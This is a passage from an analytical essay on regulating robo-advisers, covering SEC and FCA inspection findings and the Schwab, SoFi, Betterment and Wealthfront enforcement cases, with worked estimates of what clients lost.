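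Under this regime the firm sets almost everything that matters: who belongs to the group, what evidence puts a person in it and what to suggest to them. The customer's main power is to say no. That may be a sensible arrangement for someone who would otherwise leave £50,000 in a current account, but the customer does not meaningfully oversee how the suggestion is designed.

### When the client chooses a different portfolio

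Suppose a client's answers point to a cautious portfolio, but the client then moves the risk slider to aggressive. The SEC and the FCA only partly accept the argument that the firm has done its job and the client now bears the risk.

In 2017 guidance, SEC staff noted that some firms let clients choose a portfolio other than the recommended one without a chance to discuss it with an adviser. A client may therefore end up in a portfolio that the firm considers unsuitable. The staff suggest that the firm explain why it thinks a different portfolio fits better, perhaps with a pop-up that points out the mismatch, but they do not suggest forbidding the choice. The firm must still act in the client's best interest after the client has chosen.

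In the UK, a firm's duties depend on the service the client is using. If a client places an order without advice, the service is execution-only and the firm generally has less to check. A client who has received advice but wants to do something else is an "insistent client", and the firm needs to make clear that it is acting against its own recommendation. Under discretionary management, the firm takes each decision to trade, so it can't hand responsibility for suitability to the client in this way.

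The client remains responsible for answering truthfully, and a firm that asks sensible questions and receives false answers is in a much stronger position than one that never asked. But the firm is responsible for the questions, the scoring and the resulting portfolio, none of which the client can easily check.

Firms have tried to limit their liability by contract, using what lawyers call hedge clauses. Dechert's *SEC Division of Examinations Issues Risk Alert Regarding Electronic Investment Advice* (2021) reports that when SEC examiners looked at robo-advisers' agreements and other documents, more than half contained hedge clauses that could be inconsistent with the firm's fiduciary duty. Even a clause with no legal force may lead a client to conclude that they have no claim.

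### What the FCA found in 2018

The FCA reviewed seven firms that offered online discretionary management and three that gave one-off automated advice. The seven made up over half of the firms in their market at the time, so the findings are fairly representative of that young market. The three advice firms were early entrants to an even newer market.

The FCA found that many of the discretionary services did not properly evaluate clients' knowledge and experience, objectives, or capacity for loss (how much money a client could lose without serious harm to their standard of living). Some did not ask about knowledge and experience at all, because they felt their service suited everyone.

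A cheap, diversified portfolio is a reasonable choice for many people, and a beginner can benefit from one without understanding the algorithm. But a beginner may not realise that a "medium" risk score could mean losing a quarter of their money in a bad year, and a diversified portfolio doesn't suit someone who will need the money for rent in six months. If the questionnaire doesn't ask about capacity for loss, the client has no setting for expressing it.

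The automated advice services had a similar gap. They tended to rely on assumptions about clients, and some did not collect enough information about their debts and other outgoings. The client with the expensive credit card could have answered every question honestly and still received a recommendation to invest.

Most of the discretionary firms were still trading for clients but could not show that they had adequate, up-to-date information about them. If our client lost their job in March, such a firm might still be trading on the old risk score in December. The FCA holds that a firm must make sure its information isn't materially out of date when it decides to trade, so a client's failure to log in does not fully excuse the firm.

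The FCA also found that some clients of the automated advice firms could disregard a recommendation without any warning or safeguard. In some cases the final transaction differed from the one the service had recommended. This made it unclear whether the client had acted on advice, as an insistent client or on an execution-only basis, and therefore what the firm had been responsible for.

Human involvement didn't always help, because advisers sometimes intervened in the automated process without recording what they had done. Without a record, the firm couldn't tell whether the adviser had corrected a bad recommendation or spoiled a good one, and would struggle to show that the advice was suitable. It also lost the chance to learn from the case. If advisers kept changing the same recommendation for similar clients, that would be a good reason to change the algorithm.

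Managers did not always monitor the right things either. Their reports on automated advice concentrated on compliance, marketing, operations and risk. The FCA told firms to consider how they reviewed the outcomes of the service and what they would do about unsuitable recommendations. It found that some firms were more aware than others of the need to keep testing systems after launch. Some advice networks, groups of advisers operating under one firm's authorisation, were unclear about which responsibilities belonged to the network and which to the adviser.

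These findings don't support a judgement on any particular service today, because the FCA named no firms and used words like "most" and "some" instead of numbers. It also sent each firm feedback, and many then made significant changes to their disclosures and suitability checks. But the review shows that a firm could have paying clients and a working questionnaire while missing information it needed to choose a suitable portfolio.

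A later FCA review gives some idea of how human advisers compare. In February 2025 it published figures on ongoing advice from 22 of the largest advice firms, which are supposed to check regularly that their advice still suits the client. The firms had carried out these suitability checks in about 83% of cases. In most of the rest the client had declined or not responded, and in fewer than 2% the firm had made no attempt. The two FCA reviews measured different things, so they don't show which kind of service keeps better information. But the later one suggests that most clients respond when a person calls to arrange a meeting, though a sizeable minority still don't take part.

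### What the SEC found in 2021

The SEC's Division of Examinations published its findings on robo-advisers on November 9, 2021, in *Observations from Examinations of Advisers that Provide Electronic Investment Advice*. Some of the firms it inspected served retail investors or workplace retirement plans, while others supplied software to advisers and banks.

Nearly all the firms received a deficiency letter, in which examiners list the problems they have found and ask the firm to correct them. A deficiency letter is not a penalty, and it can concern a missing privacy notice as well as a faulty algorithm. Such letters are also common. In the 2019 fiscal year, the SEC's examiners carried out about 3,100 examinations of all kinds of firms and sent more than 2,000 of them. The contents of the letters in this case are therefore more informative than their number.

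The most important finding is that many firms did not test whether their platform's advice matched the objectives that clients had stated or the platform had inferred. For a basic test, staff could invent 200 clients, put them through the questionnaire, and compare the resulting portfolios with those they should get under the firm's written policy. They could do the same with a sample of real accounts. A firm that does neither doesn't know whether its software follows its clients' settings, and its clients are very unlikely to find out.

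According to Dechert, examiners also saw compliance policies that did not cover whether algorithms were performing as intended or whether rebalancing matched what firms had disclosed. Some firms that had bought their platform from another company had no procedures for assessing how that company handled these matters. The examiners warned that poor supervision raised the risk of coding, rebalancing and trading errors, and of code that failed in unusual markets. They did not publish a count of such errors, so the alert is strong evidence that checks were missing but much weaker evidence about how often clients lost money as a result.

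Questionnaires had changed less than one might have hoped since the SEC staff's 2017 guidance. Some firms based their advice on only a few data points. *SEC Warns of Robo-Adviser, Discretionary Program Compliance Issues*, from NAPA, a trade association for retirement plan advisers, reports that many did not periodically check whether accounts still met clients' needs, for instance by asking about changes in their finances. The FCA had found similar problems three years earlier in the UK, under different rules, so they may have more to do with the business model than with any one regulator. Each extra question gives a potential client another chance to give up, and each reminder takes money or attention.

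Some firms also expressly prohibited clients from imposing reasonable restrictions, or made it difficult, although this is the one setting that Rule 3a-4 is meant to guarantee. Some required a client who asked for a restriction to choose a different model portfolio. Others warned the client of negative consequences without explaining further. Some firms had not adequately disclosed that clients could impose restrictions at all, so a client who found no such option on the settings page might reasonably conclude that the right did not exist.

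Firms that relied on the rule also gave clients too little access to people. Some offered only technical support and general customer service, and some let only clients with larger accounts talk to advisers. Others restricted withdrawals of cash or securities. This matters for oversight because leaving is a client's only effective remedy against a bad setting by the firm, and the restrictions make leaving harder.

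Another SEC rule discourages small firms from using people to give advice. A small adviser can register with the SEC, instead of state by state, if it gives its advice through an interactive website. The SEC has said that such a firm may not use its staff to "elaborate or expand upon" the website's advice. Examiners found that nearly half of the firms relying on this exemption did not qualify. Many of the reasons were mundane, such as a website that wasn't interactive, but some firms failed because they gave clients access to advisers who could add to the website's advice. The SEC tightened the exemption in 2024, and firms that use it can no longer advise even a handful of clients by other means. The rule is meant to decide who regulates small firms, but as a side effect, a firm could lose its registration if its staff help clients by expanding on the website's advice.

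The alert also described good practices. Some firms tested their algorithms at least quarterly. The people who designed the algorithm usually took part, and firms often involved portfolio managers, compliance staff, internal auditors or IT staff as well. These firms used exception reports, which pick out results that fall outside expected limits, and some combined an overview of the platform with results for individual accounts. Most firms allowed only certain people to change the code, and told compliance staff in advance about substantive changes or overrides.

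Testing quarterly instead of annually can greatly reduce what clients lose to a fault. Suppose a test is certain to catch the fault from the earlier example, which costs an account 0.5% a year. If the fault is equally likely to begin on any day, it will run for an average of six months under annual testing but only about six weeks under quarterly testing. On a $20,000 account, the average loss falls from $50 to $12.50. Our client in Ohio, using a good benchmark, would need about four years to notice the fault and would have lost roughly $400 by then. Across 100,000 similar accounts, quarterly testing would save clients $3.75 million for each such fault. Real tests miss some faults, and a test that checks only whether the code follows its specification won't reveal that the specification is wrong.

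Examiners reported that firms with adequate and effective compliance programmes, whose practice matched their written procedures, had no deficiencies in portfolio management, custody or record-keeping. This is encouraging but doesn't prove that the programmes prevented problems. Well-run firms are probably good at both compliance and these other tasks, and the same examiners judged both.

Dechert doubted that the SEC's approach suited the technology. Its lawyers argued that regulators saw the main strengths of automated advice, such as scale and consistency, as a failure to treat clients as individuals. They also thought some of the SEC staff's expectations required compliance officers, investment managers and software developers to work together more closely than was yet feasible.

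The first complaint has some merit. If two clients are alike in every relevant way, they should get the same portfolio, and a human adviser who gave them different ones would need to justify it. But the examiners were mostly concerned that firms had asked clients too little to know whether they were alike. The second complaint is weaker, because the alert described firms where these groups already worked together on testing. That arrangement may still be a heavy burden for a firm with ten employees.

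The alert has most of the same limits as the FCA's review. The SEC reviewed discretionary programmes at more than two dozen advisers, but it did not name them and gave few exact figures. It also did not choose the firms at random, so examiners may have concentrated on those where they expected trouble. The findings are five years old, and the industry has since consolidated around a few large providers, which can presumably afford better testing than the small firms that have left the market.

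### Changes since the inspections

The SEC's examination priorities for the 2026 fiscal year, published in November 2025, still include automated investment tools and trading algorithms, alongside AI. Examiners planned to check whether firms' claims about these tools were accurate, whether their controls matched what they had told investors, and whether the algorithms produced advice consistent with investors' profiles or stated strategies. The last check is essentially the test that many firms had not been running in 2021. Firms can use the priorities to prepare for examinations, but the priorities create no new duties and don't show what examiners later find.

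In July 2023 the SEC proposed a rule that would have required advisers and brokers to identify conflicts of interest in the technology they use to deal with investors, including any algorithm that predicts or guides investment behaviour. If the technology put the firm's interest ahead of the investor's, the firm would have had to eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect, not just disclose it. The rule would have applied directly to settings chosen by the firm. If managers had set an algorithm to favour funds that earned the firm more, they would have had to change the algorithm, even if the client had agreed to the arrangement.

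Critics argued that the proposal's definition of the technology was so broad that it could cover an ordinary spreadsheet. They also objected to abandoning disclosure and consent, on which American securities law has long depended. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, together with 13 others.

The older standard therefore still applies. Under its duty of loyalty, an adviser must either eliminate a conflict of interest or disclose it fully and fairly enough for the client to give informed consent. A firm can choose a parameter that earns it money at some cost to the client if it explains this properly and the resulting advice is still in the client's best interest. How well this protects clients depends on whether firms describe such parameters honestly and whether clients understand the descriptions.

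## A parameter set for the firm's benefit: Schwab's cash allocations

Schwab's robo-adviser has never charged an advisory fee. It makes money partly by holding some of each client's portfolio in cash at Schwab's own bank. In 2022 Schwab paid $187 million to settle SEC charges over how it had described that cash. The case is probably the clearest public record of managers setting a parameter for the firm's benefit. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from a settled order, which needs to be read with some care.

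### How to read a settled order

In a settled order, the SEC publishes its findings and the firm accepts the penalty without admitting or denying them. No judge or jury has tested the evidence. A firm may settle because the findings are right, or because a trial would cost more and keep the story in the news for years. But SEC investigators can demand internal documents, and a firm's lawyers have strong reason to dispute a false statement of fact. Specific details, such as a percentage that managers approved, are therefore fairly reliable. Claims about motive are less reliable, and quotes in the SEC's press releases call for the most caution because officials write them partly to deter other firms.

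A firm's silence after settling doesn't mean much either. From 1972 until May 2026, the SEC settled only with defendants who agreed not to deny its allegations in public, according to Troutman's *SEC Formally Rescinds ‘No Deny’ Settlement Policy* (2026). They could still deny them in other legal proceedings, such as a lawsuit by clients, as Bloomberg Government's *SEC ‘Gag Rule’ Cancelation Removes a Settlement Bargaining Chip* explains. The SEC has said it won't enforce the old promises, according to the law firm Orrick (2026), so Schwab could now dispute its order publicly.

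The SEC also chooses which cases to bring, so the number of orders doesn't reliably show how common a problem is. The lawyer Gerald Hodgkins, in *SEC's History Undercuts Its 'Back To Basics' Rationale*, argues that enforcement has declined drastically because the agency now prefers to pursue fraud over technical violations. The SEC may therefore issue few new orders against robo-advisers for reasons that have little to do with how the firms behave.

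Finally, the SEC's charges usually concern disclosure. Clients can consent to a conflict of interest, so the SEC often has its strongest case where a firm has described one badly. An order can contain good evidence about who set a parameter and why, without any ruling on whether the firm oversaw its algorithm well.

### How Schwab set the cash share

When Charles Schwab launched its automated advice service in March 2015, it promoted the service as using "sophisticated computer algorithms" to build portfolios, and presented the cash in them as a way to manage volatility and risk. According to the SEC's order, managers had already decided themselves that the portfolios would hold at least 12.5% in cash on average, and had set the share in each one at between 6% and 29.4%. They did this largely so that Schwab's bank would earn a minimum amount of revenue. The bank lent out the cash and kept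 the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients.

The team that built the portfolios treated the cash figures as fixed constraints. In the calculation that Wealthfront publishes, this constraint would be part of W, the set of permitted weights. The software would then look for the best mix of other assets for the remaining 70.6% to 94% of the portfolio. It could do that perfectly, but adding a constraint can never improve the best result the calculation can reach, and here it would make no difference only if the ideal cash share matched the one managers had picked.

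Constraints can serve clients, as Wealthfront's caps on asset classes do by protecting them from errors in the firm's estimates. But according to the SEC, Schwab's constraint on cash allocations mainly protected its bank's revenue.

Schwab's managers had company data showing that under most market conditions the cash would leave clients with less money for the same amount of risk, according to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022). Cash does little to reduce a portfolio's risk when it replaces bonds, even though people usually think of it as a way to reduce risk. Suppose a portfolio holds 60% stocks and 40% bonds, and the firm moves 12.5% of the portfolio from bonds to cash. Stocks cause most of the ups and downs, so the risk hardly changes, but the client gives up whatever the bonds would have earned above the interest on cash.

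Schwab's disclosures to clients from March 2015 to November 2018 instead attributed the cash share to a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" and said the service would seek optimal returns. Its advertising promised no hidden fees. According to the order, Schwab rewrote the brochure within two days of critical press coverage. This shows that managers could act quickly when they thought something needed fixing, but the portfolios continued to hold between 6% and 29.4% in cash.

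The planned cash range was known before the launch, when analysts at the investment bank Raymond James warned that the drag on performance might easily exceed what clients saved in fees. Scott+Scott's *Class Action Complaint* (2021), which the law firm filed on behalf of three clients, quotes the analysts' report. It also quotes Schwab's brochure from February 2015, which acknowledged that Schwab's bank earned more when the cash share was higher and called this a "potential conflict of interest". A careful reader could have learned from the brochure that Schwab had a reason to hold a lot of cash, but the SEC objected that Schwab hadn't told clients this reason had determined the amount.

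Gurbir Grewal, then the SEC's head of enforcement, said the cash share "was decided by how much money the company wanted to make". His claim goes a little further than the order, which does not rule out other reasons.

### What the cash cost clients

The yearly cost of the cash, as a percentage of the portfolio, is:

cost = c × (a - r)

Here c is the cash share, a is the return on the alternative investment and r is the interest on the cash. If 12.5% of a portfolio earns two percentage points less than the alternative, the client loses 0.125 × 2, or 0.25% of the portfolio a year. That is about the same as a typical robo-adviser's fee. Charles Schwab's comparison of its rivals' prices in December 2025 lists 0.25% at Betterment and Wealthfront and 0.30% at E*Trade.

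The cost depends heavily on the portfolio and on interest rates. For a $20,000 account it would be:

| Cash share | Gap of 1 point | Gap of 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | $12 a year | $24 a year |
| 12.5% | $25 a year | $50 a year |
| 29.4% | $59 a year | $118 a year |

An ordinary fee is the same percentage for every client with the same balance. The cost of the cash allocation is highest for cautious clients because they hold the most cash. They pay nearly five times as much as aggressive clients if the gap between what cash earns and what the alternative would earn is the same for both. In practice the gap is probably smaller for cautious clients, since they would often otherwise hold short-term bonds, which don't earn much more than cash. In a year when bonds fall, those clients are better off with the cash.

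Estimates of the total vary because some measure Schwab's profit and others measure clients' losses. The two needn't be equal, since a client's loss depends on what the client could have earned elsewhere. According to the order, Schwab made a profit of almost $46 million. The clients' complaint cites an estimate by Backend Benchmarking, which tracks robo-advisers using real accounts. It estimated that clients were $531 million worse off over the six years to June 2021 than if they had paid a 0.30% fee and held the cash in bonds. That is about $89 million a year, or 0.16% of the $54 billion the service managed at the end of 2020, and a larger share of the smaller sums it managed before that. The estimate is rough because it extrapolates from one moderately aggressive account over a period when bonds did well.

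Schwab settled by repaying about $52 million in profits and interest and paying a $135 million penalty. The total was about four times the profit, so a firm that expected the same settlement if caught would gain from such a scheme only if it thought its chance of being caught was below about one in four. Michael Kitces, a commentator on financial planning, estimated that the payment equalled all of a robo-adviser's revenue on $75 billion of assets, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC hits Schwab robo-adviser with $187 million fine* (2022).

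Schwab also had to hire an independent consultant to review its disclosures, advertising and marketing for the service. The settlement didn't require it to reduce the portfolios' cash allocations.

### Why clients couldn't lower the cash share

Clients answered questions about their risk tolerance and time horizon, and the answers led to a strategy with its own cash share. According to the brochure, clients "cannot eliminate" the cash programme. A client could therefore cut the cash share only by choosing a riskier portfolio, although the SEC didn't put it this way.

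The sample portfolios in Charles Schwab's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* illustrate today's trade-off between cash and stocks. A retired investor who wants income holds 15% in cash and 25% in stocks. A 30-year-old saving for retirement holds 6.9% in cash and 88% in stocks. To get down to 6.9% cash, the retired investor would have to put most of their savings in stocks. Clients who want a different allocation must retake the questionnaire and change their answers, and they might have to give untrue answers to hold less cash.

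In June 2015, Charles Schwab announced a version of the service for independent advisers, who could design their own portfolios and had to hold only 4% in cash. So the software could evidently manage portfolios with less cash than Schwab required of its retail clients.

### Schwab's defence

*Schwab Statement on Settlement With SEC Related to 2015-2018 Disclosures* (2022) defends the product and its business model. Schwab called cash a key component of any sound investment strategy, and said it was proud that investors could choose to pay nothing for advice if they let the firm keep part of their money in cash. It also said that it did not hide that it earned revenue, and that the SEC had acknowledged that Schwab fixed the disclosures years earlier.

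Parts of this are persuasive. Cash is stable and easy to withdraw, and at Schwab's bank it carries federal deposit insurance of up to $250,000 per depositor. Cautious investors should usually hold more of it. Every robo-adviser has to cover its costs, and a client who loses 0.25% a year to cash is no worse off than one who pays a 0.25% fee.

However, the case for holding some cash doesn't explain why Schwab chose allocations that averaged 12.5%. If the investment case for that figure had been strong, the company's own studies should have supported it. Clients can also compare a 0.25% fee with other firms' fees in a few seconds, but to compare the cost of the cash, they would need to know what it earns, what it would earn elsewhere and how much cash a similar portfolio would normally hold.

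### The clients' lawsuit

Three clients sued in September 2021, alleging that Schwab had kept too much of their money in cash to enrich itself. A district judge dismissed the case in June 2022 (InvestmentNews, *Judge tosses class-action complaint against Schwab robo-adviser*, 2022), days before the SEC announced its settlement. The judge relied on the Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act of 1998, which bars most state-law class actions alleging misrepresentation in connection with trades in listed securities. Congress passed it to stop plaintiffs from avoiding the stricter federal rules.

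The clients appealed, and part of the appeal concerned who had controlled the trading. Schwab had done the buying and selling, but the Ninth Circuit didn't think this helped the clients' case. In *Lauren Barbiero v. Charles Schwab Investment Advisory, Inc* (2023), the judges said the complaint made plain that the clients "had control over Schwab's decision to buy and sell securities" for them. They contrasted this with an earlier case in which a trust's beneficiaries had no say in how a bank invested.

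The court seems to have meant that Schwab acted as the clients' agent. That reasonably describes their legal relationship, but it is wrong about the cash share, which clients could not set. The ruling is unpublished and doesn't bind later courts, so it doesn't establish a general doctrine about robo-advisers. Still, in this case the clients' nominal control helped Schwab defeat their claim.

Neither court decided whether the portfolios held too much cash. Clients could still sue individually, but few people would hire a lawyer to recover $50 a year. Clients' compensation came through the SEC, which put Schwab's payment into a fund for affected investors.

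### The present cash policy

Schwab still requires clients to hold cash. According to *Schwab Intelligent Portfolios Review*, the June 2026 brochure gives a range of 6% to 30% for the cash allocation, almost the same as before. It also says that the service "is not free of charge" and that clients of similar programmes might expect to pay 0.30% a year.

Charles Schwab's disclosure is much franker now. In its *Schwab Intelligent Portfolios Sweep Program General Terms and Conditions* (2024), the company acknowledges that the cash share is usually higher than in similar strategies because clients pay no fee, and that Schwab "has a conflict" in setting it.

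The interest rate follows the yield on one of Schwab's government money market funds and was 3.21% from June 1, 2026, according to Charles Schwab's *Schwab Intelligent Portfolios Sweep Program*. A portfolio with 12.5% in cash would earn about 0.12 percentage points less a year than one with that money in a bond fund yielding 4.2%. That difference is less than most rivals charge, so the service may be a good deal for some clients now. But Schwab can change both the rate and the method for calculating it.

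Clients can't easily judge the cost from their returns. *Schwab Intelligent Portfolios Review* cites Backend Benchmarking's results for a real account with 60% in stocks, compared with a benchmark that includes a 0.30% fee. The account beat the benchmark by 1.90% over the year to March 2026 and trailed it by 0.52% over three years. The one-year gain over the benchmark came mostly from a large holding of foreign stocks. Differences in fund selection like this can hide a cost of 0.1% or 0.2% a year.

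### SoFi Wealth's switch to its own funds

A firm can benefit from a single change to the fund menu as well as from a standing setting like the cash share. On April 12, 2019, SoFi Wealth, the robo-adviser of the lender SoFi, sold funds from other companies in about 20,000 client accounts and bought two new funds sponsored by its parent. The SEC (2021) found that SoFi Wealth had failed to disclose that it preferred SoFi's funds, that it wanted to use them to market the brand, and that it planned to use clients' money to give the funds a large investment on their second day of trading. A new fund with little money in it is hard to trade and unattractive to other investors, so the clients' money helped SoFi whether or not the funds were good for the clients.

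The sales also triggered taxes, which SoFi Wealth had not considered. If a client had bought a fund for $8,000 and it was worth $10,000 on the day of the switch, a 15% tax on the gain would be $300. The client had not decided to sell and had probably not changed any answers in the questionnaire.

The SEC saw a conflict of interest even though SoFi had waived the management fee on its funds, according to a commentary on JD Supra, a legal news site. The stated fee was higher than on the funds that SoFi's replaced, SoFi could withdraw the waiver later, and the parent company had a right to payments based on the fee.

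SoFi maintained that the switch was in clients' long-term interest, but it refunded the capital gains tax that September, according to InvestmentNews' *SoFi refunds investors for tax hit caused by proprietary ETFs* (2019). It later paid a $300,000 penalty, or about $15 per account, without admitting or denying the findings. The refund matters because clients could not undo the sale themselves. By the time they could see the new funds in their accounts, the sale had already created the tax liability.

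### Conflicts of interest and reach

Several of a firm's ordinary settings can create the same kind of conflict. Schwab earns revenue from its own funds, clients' cash, and the trading firms to which it sends clients' orders. Its managers choose which funds to offer, what share of a portfolio to hold in cash, and where to send orders.

A conflict of interest doesn't prove that the setting is bad. Vanguard mostly recommends its own funds, but they are cheap and a disinterested adviser might well choose them too. A better test is whether the firm would have chosen differently if it earned nothing from the choice, or if a different choice had been better for clients. This is close to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's idea of tracking, in which a system has to respond to the relevant reasons. At Schwab, the company's studies gave managers a reason to hold less cash, but according to the SEC,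 the portfolio team still had to treat the figures as fixed.

Schwab's managers would do well on all four tests for a parameter. Their setting determined the cash allocations, the software applied it, they knew from their own studies what it cost clients, and they could have changed it at any time. They had real control and used it largely to earn revenue for the bank. Sterz and colleagues would say the managers lacked fitting intentions, which the four tests don't measure.

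Clients did badly on the first test, reach. Their risk score had a large effect on how much they held in stocks, but they could not use it to choose the cash share separately. Franker disclosure helps them decide whether to join or leave, but it gives them no more control over the cash share while they stay. The problem was the parameter people had set, so more testing of the code would not have helped. Schwab's software worked as intended, unlike Betterment's and Wealthfront's in other SEC cases.

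## Client settings that the software did not carry out

Schwab's clients had no separate setting for cash. Betterment's clients must turn on tax-loss harvesting themselves, but on several hundred accounts the setting had no effect for more than two years. The SEC has also brought cases against Wealthfront and Wahed Invest, a small robo-adviser that follows Islamic law, over services that didn't run as the firms had described. Betterment, Wealthfront and Wahed all settled, so the findings are more reliable on dates and figures than on motives. The main antifraud charge in each case requires only negligence, so the orders don't show that any of the three set out to mislead clients.

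### Betterment's tax-loss harvesting

Betterment introduced tax-loss harvesting in 2014, and by January 2023 clients had turned it on for more than 275,000 accounts, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Betterment LLC* (2023). The firm paid a $9 million penalty, which went into a fund for affected clients. The SEC found that faults between 2016 and 2019 had cost clients about $4 million in potential tax benefits:

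| Fault | Accounts that lost benefits | Benefits lost | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning on alternate days | about 25,000 | $1.9 million | $76 |
| Limits on combined portfolios | at least 3,200 | $1 million | about $310 |
| Two coding errors | at least 700 | $1.1 million | about $1,570 |

Until January 2016 the software generally scanned every account for losses on each trading day. Betterment then ran into constraints on its overall trading volume, so it split clients into two groups and scanned them on alternate days. If a fund falls far enough to harvest on Tuesday but recovers on Wednesday, only the clients scanned on Tuesday get the loss. If the fund stays down for both days, everyone gets a loss, though perhaps not of the same size. Halving the number of scans should therefore cost clients much less than half the benefit, and the average cost of $76 over about three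 years is consistent with that. But Betterment did not analyse the likely effect on clients when it made the change.

It also didn't tell clients. Some of its marketing continued to promise daily scans until April 2019, and its white paper illustrated the benefits with hypothetical results that assumed daily scans. Whenever the software harvested a loss, the client got an email saying that the service "works hard for you automatically, every day".

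Betterment had told these clients that turning on tax-loss harvesting meant daily scanning, but it later changed what the setting did while leaving it on. Harvesting still ran, so in a narrow sense Betterment carried out the setting. But a test of whether software follows a client's settings has to compare what the software does with what the firm said the setting would do, because the client has no other way of knowing what they are choosing.

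In September 2017, Betterment began letting clients combine its own portfolio with one designed by another manager. For each asset class, Betterment ranked up to three similar funds. The same fund could be the first choice in one portfolio and the second choice in the other, so the software might sell it at a loss in one portfolio and buy it back in the other within 30 days, creating a wash sale. To prevent this, Betterment blocked tax-loss harvesting in any asset class where the rankings clashed.

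That was a reasonable engineering choice, but clients didn't know that adding a second portfolio would partly disable harvesting. One disclosure even suggested that harvesting would continue as before in the rest of the account. About 5,600 accounts had more than one portfolio with harvesting turned on before Betterment explained the limits in January 2019.

The coding errors were simpler and much worse for the affected clients. From April 2016, two of Betterment's databases failed to exchange data properly, and the software treated harvesting as off in at least 150 accounts whose owners had turned it on. A separate error, starting in November 2015, did the same to more than 600 accounts held by joint trusts. Turning harvesting on had no effect for these clients, which made the setting what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option.

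### How the coding errors came to light

Betterment learned of both coding errors from other people. A client's inquiry in June 2018 alerted it to the joint trust error, which had lasted more than two and a half years. In January 2019, an inquiry from an outside investment adviser whose clients used the platform alerted it to the database error, which had lasted nearly three years.

Most clients had little chance of noticing the errors. Betterment emailed them when it harvested a loss, so the only sign of a fault was a lack of emails, which could also mean that there were no losses to harvest. If a working service found a loss in 40% of quarters, each independent of the others, six quarters in a row would pass without an email about 5% of the time. A client who kept careful track would therefore need a year and a half to become fairly sure that something was wrong. If losses turned up in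 only 20% of quarters, as they might in a rising market, the client would need three and a half years, which is longer than either error lasted.

The outside adviser was probably better placed than a client with a single account to notice that a setting wasn't being carried out, because it could compare accounts. If the software harvests losses in one client's account in a bad month but not in a similar one, the adviser has reason to ask why.

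Two client inquiries ended the two errors, which together lasted about 2,000 account-years if all the affected accounts were open throughout. That is roughly one effective inquiry per 1,000 account-years with a setting switched off by mistake. The true rate may be somewhat higher, because some accounts opened later and other clients may have asked without getting the error fixed.

Detection through complaints also works worst for rare faults. An error that turned off harvesting in every account would probably bring hundreds of complaints within weeks, but few people could report an error that affects only 150 accounts.

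Clients whose accounts were scanned on alternate days had even less sign that anything was wrong, since they still received harvest emails. A client with ten harvests could in principle have noticed that they all fell on the same set of alternate trading days, which would happen by chance only once in 512 cases, but it is hard to imagine anyone checking.

Betterment's staff could have found the coding errors with a routine comparison of the accounts whose owners had turned on harvesting and the accounts the software was scanning. But the SEC found that from March 2016 to October 2017, Betterment did not keep accurate records of which clients had turned on the service. The firm could not produce those records when investigators asked for them. Its records of which clients had chosen another manager's portfolio had a similar gap. The SEC did not say that poor records had delayed the discovery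 of the errors. But without accurate records, the comparison would have been unreliable, and a client in a dispute might have struggled to prove what they had chosen.

David Goldstone, who manages research at Condor Capital Wealth Management, told Financial Planning that robo-advisers "clearly need to have robust systems in place to identify errors". In July 2017, Betterment adopted a policy requiring its chief compliance officer, or someone acting for them, to assess whether software changes called for new disclosures. Two months later, the firm launched combined portfolios without disclosing the limits on harvesting. Compliance staff reviewed the disclosures and engineers changed the algorithm, but until April 2021 Betterment lacked adequate procedures to ensure that the two groups shared the necessary information. It then introduced a yearly review of disclosures involving both groups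 and wrote guidance for engineers on when to consult the lawyers.

### What Betterment did for the affected clients

Betterment corrected the code quickly once it knew about the faults, but it compensated few of the people affected. It knew the database error had lasted nearly three years, yet it told clients only that they might have missed harvests in 2018, and credited some of them a total of about $28,600 for that year. It did not tell any other joint trust clients about the error affecting their accounts, because it wrongly concluded that nobody had lost anything. It paid the outside adviser's clients about $9,000 for the limits on combined portfolios, but paid nobody else affected by those limits. These payments total less than 1% of the $4 million.

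Only money can make up for a missed tax-loss harvest, because the loss is gone once the fund recovers. Turning the service back on in 2019 therefore did not help a client who could have used a loss in 2016.

On July 23, 2018, a few weeks after learning of the joint trust error, Betterment added a term to its advisory contract that denied liability for failing to harvest a particular loss at a particular time. The SEC did not connect the two events, but it found that Betterment had breached its fiduciary duty by changing the contract without notice. Until early 2023, the contract left it to clients to check the website from time to time for changes.

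The full cost became public only after an SEC examination led to an investigation, as the SEC (2023) explained when it announced the settlement.

### Is one percent a small failure?

Betterment (2023) replied that the problems involved "less than a percent" of all the losses it had harvested since 2014. It expected a median payout of under $100 per affected customer, and estimated that the service had saved customers hundreds of millions of dollars in tax. It said it had dealt with the coding and disclosure problems by 2019.

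Most of this is fair. Harvesting costs clients nothing beyond the ordinary fee, and it worked for the great majority of them. The coding errors affected about 0.3% of the accounts where clients had ever turned it on. It would make little sense for a firm to spend $20 million a year to prevent a $4 million loss, and a client who stood to lose $76 had no good reason to spend evenings auditing the service.

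But Betterment got the one percent by dividing the losses affected over roughly three years of faults by all the losses it had harvested in about nine years, including those of clients who joined after it had fixed the problems. The proportion during the faulty years must have been higher. Counted by accounts instead of losses, the share affected was about 9% (more than 25,000 out of 275,000). The median also hardly reflects the clients whose switch did not work, because there were too few of them to move it, even though they lost about twenty times as much on average as those scanned on alternate days.

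The percentage also measures harm, and a firm can have poor oversight without doing much harm. Betterment could calculate the figure in 2023 because by then it had reconstructed what went wrong. In 2017 it didn't know the coding errors existed, so it had no grounds for thinking they were small.

### Wealthfront's wash sales

From October 2012 to mid-May 2016, Wealthfront's white paper on tax-loss harvesting stated that the company monitored all of each client's accounts to avoid any transaction that might trigger a wash sale. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Wealthfront Advisers, LLC* (2018), the software "was not programmed" to do this. At least 31% of the accounts enrolled in tax-loss harvesting had wash sales during that time. Wealthfront paid $250,000 to settle this and unrelated charges, in one of the SEC's first two enforcement actions against robo-advisers (SEC, 2018).

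The SEC found that rebalancing or client-directed transactions could result in wash sales. *SEC Charges Wealthfront, Hedgeable With False Disclosures* (Thrasher and Steinberger, 2018) quotes Wealthfront's reply, which gives a withdrawal and a change of risk score as examples. Suppose the software sells our Ohio client's US stock fund on March 2 at a $500 loss and buys a similar one. On March 16 the client raises their risk score, and the software buys more US stocks to match. If it buys the original fund, that creates a wash sale, and the client may have to wait years to use some of the loss. The client has undermined the tax-loss harvesting setting by using the risk setting correctly, and the settings page would not show this.

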